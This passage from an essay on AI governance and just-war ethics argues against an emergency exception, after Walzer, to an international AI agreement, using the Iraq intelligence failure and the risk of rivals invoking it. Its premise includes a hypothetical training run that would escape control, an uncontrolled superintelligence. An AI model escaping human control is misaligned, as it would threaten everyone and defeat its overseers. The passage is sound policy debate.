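But nobody in power will ever have such clean numbers. In 2003 the American and British governments were confident about Iraqi weapons that did not exist. With AI, officials would be judging a machine nobody has built yet, on evidence they would mostly keep secret, in a contest they also want to win. Even an honest official could make the same mistake, and people who believed humanity was at stake would find it very hard to reconsider.

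Rivals could use the exception too, just as they could use a rule allowing preventive war. *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* asks whether an enemy may invoke it. For AI the answer has to be yes, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten Russians and Nigerians as much as Americans. A government that sincerely thought American projects would end the world could use the exception to justify cutting off power to an American city. Members who would call that attack a crime can't consistently write the exception into their own agreement.

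Coady's ban without exceptions would in principle require a leader to let everyone die, and few people will believe that she should. Walzer's position is easier to accept if it governs how people judge a leader afterwards and gives no institution advance permission to break the rule. If an agreement listed killing hospital patients among its emergency measures, officials would be more likely to plan for it, build forces to do it and look for occasions to use them. Without that clause, a president who learned that a training run due to finish that night would almost certainly escape control could still break the rule. She would then have to show an independent court what she knew and what else she had tried, and accept punishment if she had been reckless. Fear of prison might make some leaders hesitate, which is a drawback if they are right about the danger. But a leader convinced that everyone,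 including her, would otherwise die should readily accept a trial.
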